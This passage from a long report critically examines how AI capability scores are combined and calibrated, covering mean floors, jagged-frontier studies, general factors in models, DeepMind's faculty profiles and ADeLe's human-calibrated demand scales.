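| 0.01% | 1.5% | 24% | 17 |
| 0.0001% | 0.2% | 15% | 66 |

The models' test results are identical in every row. By this measure, GPT-5 is four times as good as GPT-4 with a 1% floor and 66 times as good with the smallest floor. GPT-4's score is more sensitive to the floor because it has four zeros and GPT-5 has one. The area measure is steadier, but GPT-5's 24% would still become about 36% with a 1% floor.

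The floor can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose another system scores 20% in every domain, so its geometric mean is 20% with any of the last three floors. GPT-5 is well ahead of it with a 1% floor but behind it with a 0.0001% floor.

Fourati describes the floor as the smallest ability that a test could detect. By that standard, 0.0001% is far too low, because a grader would need about a million trials to expect one success. The published domain scores are whole points out of ten, so the smallest result above zero is 10%. A 10% floor gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 49%, not far below its ordinary average of 57%. Lowering the floor from 10% to 0.0001% accounts for about four-fifths of the fall from 57% to 15%, and nothing in the test results could justify doing so.

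GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of floor, weights or exponent can put GPT-4 ahead.

Strict averages have a related problem even when no score is zero. Fourati also applied the method to 17 benchmark scores for four models from 2025. The means below come from the scores for two of those models.

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 58.2 | 56.5 |
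| Geometric mean | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| Harmonic mean | 10.8 | 16.8 |

GPT-5.1 leads on the ordinary average and trails on the other two. One reason is a real weakness in understanding what is on a computer screen. It scored 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill, while Claude scored 36.2%. But MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, affects the harmonic mean even more. Claude solved 1.6% of these problems and GPT-5.1 solved 1.0%. Matching Claude on them would have raised GPT-5.1's harmonic mean to 14.2, while matching Claude on ScreenSpot-Pro would have raised it only to 12.9. The harmonic mean therefore gives more weight to a gap of 0.6 points, which could easily be luck, than to a gap of almost 33.

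### The weakest-domain rule

The generalised mean approaches the lowest score as its exponent falls towards minus infinity, so the strictest rule rates a system by its weakest domain alone. Hendrycks and colleagues offer some support for this rule by comparing a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power.

The rule would have revealed GPT-5's missing memory, but it discards nearly all other information. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero, although GPT-5 did better in seven domains. Fourati rejects the rule because the score rises only when the worst domain improves. The rule would also give a blind adult zero if visual processing were one of the domains, and nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence.

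The weakest-domain score also depends on how the domains are divided. Working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval could reasonably form one domain called memory. GPT-5 has 8 of the 30 points there, so its weakest-domain score would rise from 0% to 27% without any change in the model.

The right way to combine scores depends on how a job uses the abilities. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of reading tasks and 40% of mathematics tasks. If half the work is reading and half is mathematics, it gets 65% of the work right, which is the average of the two scores. If every piece of work needs both abilities and the failures are independent, it gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% right. If every piece needs both, the minimum score, 40%, is correct only if every reading failure falls on work where the system would have failed the mathematics anyway.

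A strength can also sometimes compensate for a weakness. Developers make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it long documents to read, and for its unreliable recall by giving it search tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make systems look more general than they are. Rereading everything, for example, takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task builds up days or weeks of information. For shorter tasks, a workaround may be all the user needs, so a model's score of zero on one ability may not limit the system people actually use. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning.

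### The jagged frontier experiment

The word "jagged" became common after a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On one set of 18 tasks that suited the model, such as proposing and marketing a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

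The researchers also chose a task that seemed similar but that GPT-4 would get wrong. Consultants had to recommend a business strategy from a spreadsheet and interview notes, and details in the interviews changed the meaning of the figures. About 84% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

A firm that averaged all 19 tasks would find a large benefit from GPT-4, but a consultant who used it for the strategy task because of that average would probably have done better alone. The experiment doesn't show how common such tasks are, because the researchers chose this one for its difficulty. It also measured people working with a model from 2023, and current models may handle the same case easily.

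Users may not notice when they have crossed the frontier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite the consultants' results alongside a 2025 trial by METR. Experienced programmers in that trial, working on projects they knew well, took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

### Why an average doesn't tell users when to trust a system

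Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this as a problem of missing information and illustrates it with a bridge. The pylons are tasks that the system can do correctly. Between them are planks, which sag more the longer they are, just as the system's answers become less reliable further from what it knows. Suppose that the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans. The average span under the walker is

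0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A walker who can accept an average of 6 metres would trust the bridge if given the first figure but refuse it if given the second. Statisticians call this effect the inspection paradox. It also explains why a passenger who reaches a bus stop at a random time is likely to arrive during one of the longer gaps between buses.

The full model places the pylons at random, with an average of λ per unit of distance. The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected squared error on such a task is 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap would suggest. If q is the squared error at which the system stops being worth using, a user who can't see the gaps should adopt it only if

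q ≥ 1/(3λ)

A user who can see the expected error on each task gets more value from the same system, with the same average reliability, because they can use it for the safe tasks and skip the rest. When q is exactly 1/(3λ), using the system for everything is worth nothing on average, but by Gans's formula, the selective user would still get about a third of the value of a system that never made mistakes.

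In this analogy, a better system is a bridge with more pylons. Doubling the number on the example bridge shortens the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, and 80% of the walk is still over the longer ones. Gans concludes that larger models become more reliable without becoming more even, which is true of relative differences. But every span on the new bridge is under 6 metres, so the walker no longer needs to know which spans are longer. A system can therefore become safe enough for a particular use while staying just as uneven in relative terms.

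The model is theoretical, with deliberately simple assumptions. It doesn't establish that ordinary users meet more errors than benchmarks suggest. That would follow if benchmarks counted every gap once, regardless of its length, but many benchmark makers look for hard questions, so their tests may contain more weak spots than everyday work does. The argument about selective use doesn't depend on how benchmarks count gaps, because even if the average is too high or too low, users can't learn from it which tasks to hand over.

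### The case for one number

Combining scores would lose little if a system that was good at one thing were reliably good at the rest. This is partly true of people. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor usually explains 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test results.

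The figures for language models are higher. Ilić and Gignac found in 2024 that one general factor explained 65.6% of the variation in benchmark results, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75%, and Krakauer reports 90%.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
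|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies used different statistical methods, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but all three point to a strong general factor. This is good evidence that one number can predict much of a model's performance on common benchmarks, and it helps explain why the Epoch Capabilities Index works as well as it does.

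The factor may come partly from mixing old and new models. Newer models are better at almost everything, just as adults beat small children at both arithmetic and vocabulary. A sample that spans several years will therefore show strong correlations between test scores, even if models of the same age specialise in different things. Models also learn from much of the same text, and developers try to improve results on the same well-known tests.

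Krakauer used four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming to check for changes over time. One factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. The drop fits the idea that models began to specialise when developers trained some of them to reason at length. But Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. With so few, one factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the abilities were unrelated.

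A strong general factor is also compatible with a very uneven profile. Consider three invented models and a median person on two tests.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 5% |
| Model B | 60% | 10% |
| Model C | 80% | 15% |
| Median person | 50% | 90% |

The models' scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, so anyone who knows the pattern can work out both scores from one number. Yet model C is well above the median person on the first test and far below on the second. Factor analysis is based on differences between models, so an ability that every model lacks doesn't affect the result. If every model in a sample had scored zero for memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the general factor would have been just as strong.

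The choice of benchmarks matters for the same reason. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure partly as a warning that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* objects that existing efforts don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people. A single number can therefore be useful for ranking models even if it is a poor way to compare any of them with a person.

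### The objection to the word "jagged"

The ARC Prize Foundation considers "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it argues that models can automate work in a field if they know enough about it and its answers can be checked exactly, as in programming. On this view, a model's strengths depend on which kinds of task it was trained on. The foundation says human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the field in this way.

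If that is right, weak spots should be easier to predict than Gans's randomly placed pylons suggest. A user could predict them by asking whether developers had an easy way to check answers to similar questions. METR's November results fit this pattern, since models did very well on coding tasks with checkable answers but designed no useful new tests of AI ability.

Later results have weakened the foundation's stronger claim, that models remain tied to task-specific training. It made this claim in spring 2026, when leading models scored below 1% on its games. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had completed every level of a private set whose designers had tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Training on large numbers of similar games might partly explain this result. The foundation suspects something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3's reasoning used their standard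 colour numbering, which the prompt never mentioned. But such training would have to explain a rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months on games the models hadn't seen.

The dispute is about whether uneven scores come from training or from something deeper. An average loses the same information in either case.

### Beating people in 80% of domains

Another way to get a single number is to count the domains in which a system beats people. Suppose two systems each beat the median person in eight domains out of ten. In each of the other two, the first system is 2 points behind and the second scores zero. Both systems get 80% by this count, although the first is close to general human ability and the second may be far from it.

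The count also depends on how the list divides the domains. A system that beats people only in mathematics wins one domain out of ten, or 10%. If someone splits mathematics into arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, the same system wins five out of fourteen, or 36%.

The 80% figure also doesn't show how long the remaining domains will take. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly some gaps have closed. When the full GPQA science test came out in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year. Other gaps have lasted for decades. Computers could multiply large numbers long before they could recognise a cat in a photograph. Sarma and colleagues think AI may remain exceptional in some domains and weak in others.

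Even within one domain, it can be unclear whether a system outperforms people. Margondai and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on AI research tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

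## Can each ability be placed on its own human scale?

A capability profile gives a separate value for each ability, so a high score in mathematics can't hide a lack of memory. But the values can be compared only if they share a unit. Researchers have tried two units based on people. One is the system's percentile in a human sample, and the other is how few people succeed at the hardest items the system can manage.

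### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026, proposes profiles made of percentiles. It divides cognition into ten faculties, and the last two combine several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in text, images and sound |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters for the task |
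| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Keeping and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses, switching approach |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding suitably |

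Under the protocol, evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers, and should include some that people find easy and machines find hard. A large sample of educated adults then does the same tasks. Finally, the evaluators work out the system's percentile in each faculty, and the ten percentiles form its profile.

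The paper's three example profiles are hypothetical. Its researchers see large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how weakness in each faculty affects real work.

A faculty score can hide gaps, as the domain scores within the AGI score do. Memory, for example, includes general knowledge, memory for events, and remembering to do something later, so a system with encyclopaedic knowledge but no record of yesterday's conversation might still reach a respectable percentile.

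### Above the median in all ten

One of the example systems is above the sample median in every faculty. This sounds like an ordinary level of ability, but few people reach it. Half the sample is above the median in any one faculty. If the faculties were independent, the share above the median in all ten would be

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

People's scores on different mental tests are correlated, which raises the share. In a simple model, each of a person's ten scores is the sum of a general ability and a separate component for that faculty, both normally distributed. The share then depends on the correlation between any two faculties.

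| Correlation between faculties | People above the median in all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.3 | 3.6%, or 1 in 27 |
| 0.5 | 9.1%, or 1 in 11 |
| 0.7 | 17%, or 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 50% |

At a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 is above the median in all ten abilities. The general ability and the separate components vary equally at that correlation. A person is above the median in every ability if all ten separate components are higher than the general ability with its sign reversed. The reversed number must then be the lowest of 11 random draws from the same distribution, and each draw is equally likely to be the lowest.

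According to Krakauer, one factor usually explains 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test results, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 between tests. Between 6% and 13% of people would then be above the median in all ten faculties, so a system that was barely above the median in each would do something that roughly nine in ten people do not.

This doesn't mean that it would be better than nine people in ten, since half the sample would have a higher average than a system exactly at the median in every faculty. With a correlation of 0.5, about 9% of people would score higher than that system in every faculty, another 9% would score lower in every faculty, and the other 82% would score higher in some and lower in others. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes a system above all ten medians as matching the capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each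 faculty separately, but the people who make up that half differ from one faculty to another.

Real systems are too uneven to reach the human median in all ten faculties at the same time, so when a system reaches it in the last faculty, it may be far above it in the others. A system at the 50th percentile in social cognition and the 95th in the other nine would have a much higher average than most people, and hardly anyone could match it in all ten.

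The paper's most demanding example is a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, one person in 10²⁰ would reach that level, so almost certainly nobody alive would. With a correlation of 0.5 between faculties, the model gives about one person in 100,000. Even then, a sample of 1,000 adults would probably contain no one who matched the system.

Measurement error also matters more when a system has to pass ten tests. Suppose a system is truly above every median, but each measurement has an independent 10% chance of putting it below. It would pass all ten 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. The researchers ask evaluators to report the uncertainty in every faculty score, but evaluators also need the joint uncertainty to support a claim about all ten.

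### ADeLe's 18 scales

Percentiles compress the top of the human range. The 99th and 99.99th percentiles are less than one point apart, although one person in 100 reaches the 99th and only one in 10,000 reaches the 99.99th. A scale based on rarity can place these people further apart.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, present such a scale. Their method, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), rates test items before it rates systems. Each item gets a level from 0 to 5+ on 18 dimensions, according to how much of each it demands. Eleven dimensions are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and attention. Five are areas of knowledge. The last two are volume, which reflects how long the item takes a competent person, and atypicality, which reflects how unlikely the item is to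 have appeared elsewhere. (A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.)

In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this test might be rated level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and three examples for each level. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 items and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. This shows that the model applied the descriptions much as the researchers did, but not how many people could answer the items.

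To find a system's ability in one dimension, the researchers select items on which no other demand is higher, then plot the system's success rate at each level of that dimension. The ability score is roughly the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same title, illustrate this with Llama-3.1-405B, which answered 62% of the selected natural-science items correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 items would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. Adding new AI models to the study wouldn't change the ability score either, whereas item response theory normally estimates abilities and item difficulties from the whole group of models.

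The profile can also explain failures that an average would not predict. The preprint describes an imaginary system with four abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability, 2.25, is well above the task's average demand of 1.25. The system will still probably fail, because the task requires level 4 in the second ability and the system has only level 2.

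A small DeepSeek model took four tests that all supposedly measure reasoning, and scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Its three reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical GSM8K items demand level 2 or less of these abilities, while OlymMATH Hard items demand around 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA demands less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but much more scientific knowledge, which explains why the model did slightly worse on it.

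### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings by using them to predict which items each of 15 language models would get right. For each model, they trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on the item ratings and the model's past results. They compared the random forest with a language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the items.

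The measure is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Guessing at random scores 0.5, and so does a prediction based only on the model's average accuracy, because that prediction is the same for every item.

| Items to predict | From the demand ratings | From the question text |
|---|---|---|
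| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings do no better on familiar tasks, but they lose less when the material changes. This is good evidence that they capture something general about what makes items hard for language models. The results were weaker for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is a shortage of very hard items. All 15 models are now old, so the shortage would be worse for current ones.

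Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks. That number seems to come from GPT-4o's 0.88, which is for familiar tasks and isn't an accuracy. The difference matters because accuracy can be high without any skill at prediction. GPT-4o got 71% of the items right, so someone who predicted success every time would be 71% accurate but would score only 0.5 on the researchers' measure.

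### From school tests to the world's population

Zhou and colleagues intended each additional level to mean that about a tenth as many people could solve the item. They based this on a rule of thumb drawn partly from education statistics and left a proper calibration to later work. Romero and colleagues attempted that calibration with existing human results.

They began with text-only questions from five sources.

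| Source | Questions used | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 64 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries |
| TIMSS | 300 | Pupils aged about 10 and 14 in many countries |
| ICAR, a public reasoning test | 25 | Mostly students and other volunteers, many in the United States |
| UK Biobank | 13 | 168,415 adults, mostly aged 40 to 69 |
| ReliabilityBench | 401 | 189 adults in Britain and the United States |

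A language model rated every question on the ADeLe scales. Five language models then estimated what share of the world's population would answer it correctly. For example, one PISA question gives a formula linking a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and asks for his walking speed if each pace is 0.80 metres. 19% of the pupils solved it. The prompt for this question described it, the pupils and the 19% result, then asked how a random person alive in 2025 would do, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health. The researchers repeated each request in 27 wordings.

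The reference group is everyone, including babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this can make "human level" easier for AI to reach than if the reference group were healthy, educated adults. They argue that the choice of group matters little once the scale is fixed, because any group of people can then be placed on it, just as we can measure anyone's foot in units based on an average foot.

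The next step converts each estimated success rate p into a level. With base B, the formula is

L = −log_B(p)

With base 10, an item that 10% of people can solve is at level 1, and one that 1% can solve is at level 2. The researchers then checked whether these levels rose in step with the ADeLe ratings. For each dimension, they took the items where that dimension had the highest demand, averaged the estimated levels at each rating, and fitted a straight line. If the slope is m, the calibrated base is 10^m. The slope for volume was 1.5, so each extra level of volume divides the number of people who succeed by 10^1.5, or about 32.

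| Dimension | Fitted base | Drop in successful people from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 1,000,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | 87,000-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 2,000-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 670-fold |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 | 100-fold |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 9-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 7-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5-fold |

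If every base were 10, every entry in the last column would be 10,000-fold. An AI system with ability 4 in both attention and comprehension would look equally strong in both on a radar chart, but far fewer people would reach that level in attention than in comprehension. Romero and colleagues suggest moving some comprehension items down the scale and writing harder ones for the top. The slope for modelling other minds was negative, which would mean that higher levels are easier. They attribute this to having too few items.

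### Formulas that don't agree

The paper uses more than one version of the conversion. It attributes to ADeLe the formula log_B(√B/p), which puts every item half a level higher than −log_B(p) does, and it uses the same half-level shift when checking the ratings against base 10. The published description of ADeLe has a third rule, in which about one person in 10^(l−1) solves an item at level l.

| Rule, with base 10 | Level of an item that 10% solve | Share who solve a level 5 item |
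|---|---|---|
| −log₁₀(p) | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| log₁₀(√10/p) | 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| One in 10^(l−1) | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |

The shift changes any statement about how many people could match a system, but it doesn't affect the fitted bases, because moving every point by half a level leaves the slope of the line unchanged. The second rule also fails at level 0, where it implies that 316% of people solve an item.

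Zhou and colleagues give another definition, in which an item's level is the highest l for which at least 95% of samples of 10^l people include someone who solves it. But larger samples are more likely to include a solver, so if the condition holds at one level, it holds at every higher level, and there is no highest l. The definition would make sense with "lowest" in place of "highest". An item that 10% of people can solve would then be at level 2, because only 65% of ten-person samples include a solver but nearly all hundred-person samples do. That agrees with the rule in the last row of the table.

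Both papers also state that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success, which are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The log-odds are zero at a 50% chance of success and negative below it. Halving a positive number leaves it positive, so under this rule a system that succeeds more than half the time on easy items could never drop below 50% on hard ones. But the fitted curves drop below 50%, and the ability score depends on that drop.

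A more serious problem is that Romero and colleagues describe the fitted data in two ways. In some places, they say the levels reflect how many people would succeed. In others, they say a high base means AI models' errors grow quickly, and they attribute volume's steep slope to the effect of long inputs on "a transformer model", the type of network behind most language models. The method they describe supports the first reading, since the success rates are estimates for people.

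The advice about knowledge is inconsistent too. According to the text, the base of 5.1 for knowledge needs no change, but the calibration is recommended in the caption to the plots because many bases are below 10. Over four levels, using 10 instead of 5.1 makes a 15-fold difference.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues checked their method on a smaller problem. They gave the language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people or pupils from one country, and asked for the success rate of everyone who took the test. They also report the difference between the subgroup's rate and the full group's rate, which is the error someone would get by making no adjustment.

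| Test | Average error, language models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation, language models | Correlation, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the adjustment reduced the error by 37% to 56%, depending on the model. On TIMSS, errors were slightly smaller than without adjustment for two of the five models and larger for the other three, and all five ordered the questions less accurately. The unadjusted figures are averages over groups, so the comparison is approximate. The paper's conclusion that the method keeps errors low and preserves the ranking therefore fits ICAR much better than TIMSS.

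The TIMSS errors also follow a pattern across countries. The correlation was about 0.59 for a cluster that includes the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 for one that includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues present this as a useful measure of cultural distance. It is also a bad sign for a scale meant to represent the world, because most people live outside the first cluster.

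Extrapolating to the world population is much harder than extrapolating from a subgroup to its own test. On ICAR, the estimated world success rates differed from the volunteers' actual rates by an average of 17 percentage points with DeepSeek V3.1 and 34 with Grok 3. Some difference is reasonable because the volunteers were mostly young and educated, but the two models' estimates can't both be right.

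Average error in percentage points is also a poor test of a logarithmic scale. If 0.1% of people can solve an item and a model estimates 1%, the error is less than one point, but the item is placed a whole level too low. A ten-point error on an item that half of people can solve moves the item by only about a tenth of a level. The validation is therefore least informative about the hard items, which matter most for advanced AI.

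Other research gives reason to doubt that language models can judge how hard people find a question. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions without any student results. The correlation between estimated and real difficulty was only 0.34 for GPT-5, lower than the 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1, and the models tended to underestimate difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found the same tendency in GPT-5.4 on a reading and writing test. Romero and colleagues gave their models a real success rate to start from, which should help a lot. But when the data come only from schoolchildren, the models still have to estimate what adults have forgotten.

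### The top of a human scale

Even perfect human data would run out. If exactly one person among eight billion can solve an item, its level in base 10 is

−log₁₀(1/8,000,000,000) = 9.9

Nobody could solve a harder item, so the formula would give it an infinite level. An item slightly beyond the best person would get the same infinite level as one far beyond. The half-level shift puts the limit at 10.4 instead, and the one-in-10^(l−1) rule puts it at 10.9.

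If each dimension has its own base, each also has its own limit, about 6.6 for volume with a base of 32 and about 48 for comprehension with a base of 1.6. These limits hold only if the fitted lines continue far beyond any item in the data, which nobody has tested.

Researchers reach the practical limit much sooner, because they can't estimate how many people can solve an item unless their sample includes some who can. Among the 168,415 people who took the UK Biobank test, about 17 would solve a one-in-10,000 item, and probably none would solve a one-in-a-million item. ReliabilityBench's 189 participants are too few to reliably distinguish a one-in-100 item from a one-in-1,000 item. Choosing experts for the hard items would help, but evaluators would then have to know how many such experts exist in the world.

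ADeLe's scales can in principle continue upwards, because their levels are defined by written descriptions, which can refer to tasks that no person can do. In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of descriptions, running from 5 to 10+, for items that the first set puts at the top. The highest of these levels could no longer mean that a certain share of people succeed. A percentile profile can't be extended this way, and an ability that people lack, such as perceiving the world with lidar, has no human percentile.

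Some ability scores above 5 depend on the assumption that success falls to zero at level 20. ADeLe has few items at level 5+ and no separate levels beyond it, so the researchers fix each curve by adding an artificial point at level 20 and giving it half the total weight in the fit. If a model still answers many level 5+ items correctly, its score partly reflects how quickly the curve has to fall to reach that point.

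### Do people and machines find the same items hard?

A level based on human success is useful for describing a machine only if the machine also succeeds less often as the level rises. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may work very differently in people and AI, but reply that their errors are correlated if researchers find a good measure of difficulty. Their main evidence is the addition and anagram experiments mentioned in the first section, from a 2024 study led by Lexin Zhou, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. In those experiments, the models' success fell along a smooth S-shaped curve as difficulty rose.

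Newer studies find a moderate link on more varied material. *HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language and found an average rank correlation of 0.52 between their scores. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and models' accuracy. This link is about as strong, and it is negative because accuracy should fall as problems get harder. A correlation of this size leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation in rank unexplained. A batch of level 4 items will probably be harder for a model than a batch of level 2 items, but the levels are a poor guide to how hard any one item will be.

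The link can disappear when all the questions come from one benchmark. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) used the results of many language models to estimate how difficult questions were, then compared those estimates with measures based on people. Most datasets showed little or no positive correlation. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, the correlations were mostly zero or negative. Questions within a benchmark often cover a narrow range of difficulty, so small differences between people and machines can hide the overall trend. This may partly explain the lack of positive correlation, but it wouldn't explain the negative results.

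*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) also found no reliable link, but it studied language models that mark pupils' short answers, and it measured human difficulty by how often human markers disagreed. Markers may disagree because the instructions are vague, while models may make errors because of a child's spelling. The finding is weaker evidence about answering questions than about marking answers.

The link also seems to weaken at the top of the human range. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles with no correct judgments and 46.8% of those with three, with a steady rise in between. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles with no correct judgments. The researchers looked for a common cause in these puzzles and found none. Three judgments are too few to show that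 a puzzle is beyond people in general, but the result shows that ordinary people's failure on a puzzle may reveal little about whether a strong model can solve it.

ADeLe's predictions are the best evidence that several scales work better than one. A puzzle that demands much knowledge but little reasoning can be hard for most people and easy for a language model, which would weaken any correlation based on a single difficulty rating. Separate ratings for knowledge and reasoning account for this. However, the random forest learns from each model's own results, so it could predict well even if a model did better on items with higher demands. Success did fall as demands rose on most of the 18 dimensions, but by very different amounts. For attention, nearly all the models succeeded at levels 1 and 2 and failed at level 5. For knowledge of the social sciences, the curves were much flatter, so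 an ability score there is less useful for predicting which questions a model will get right.

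## Which kind of figure suits which decision?

Few decisions need a full capability profile. A company that wants to automate a job needs to know how a system compares with the people who do the job now, and how good it is at whichever required ability it is weakest in. A safety team needs to know whether the system can do something dangerous at all. A researcher who follows the field needs a scale that systems won't reach the top of next year. A newspaper reader mainly needs to know which people the system outperformed.

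### Replacing or assisting a worker

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, matched the abilities of six AI models to the needs of real jobs. Adapting the ADeLe method, they had two language models rate how much of each ability was demanded by each of 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 5. They began with 18 abilities, dropped two on which the raters disagreed, and merged the rest into eight because hard questions tended to demand several abilities at once.

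They also surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehouses to programming. Each employee chose the five activities that mattered most in their job. For each activity, the employees imagined a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most.

| Ability | Average estimate for the six models | Accuracy on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 5.59 | 59% |
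| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65% |
| Language | 4.02 | 59% |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.70 | 59% |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 56% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57% |
| Reasoning about causes and uses of objects | 1.22 | 57% |
| Keeping track of unseen objects | 0.29 | 46% |

The estimates are logarithms, with one unit corresponding to one level of demand, and they differ far more than the accuracies do. They are better for comparing models on one ability than for comparing abilities, because Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 in one ability is as demanding as level 4 in another. The three lowest estimates are the hardest to separate statistically from the others.

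Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 work activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. Both were well ahead of the other four models in combining and controlling information, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a large lead in planning. The activities that were both important to employees and well suited to the models were research, administration and data analysis.

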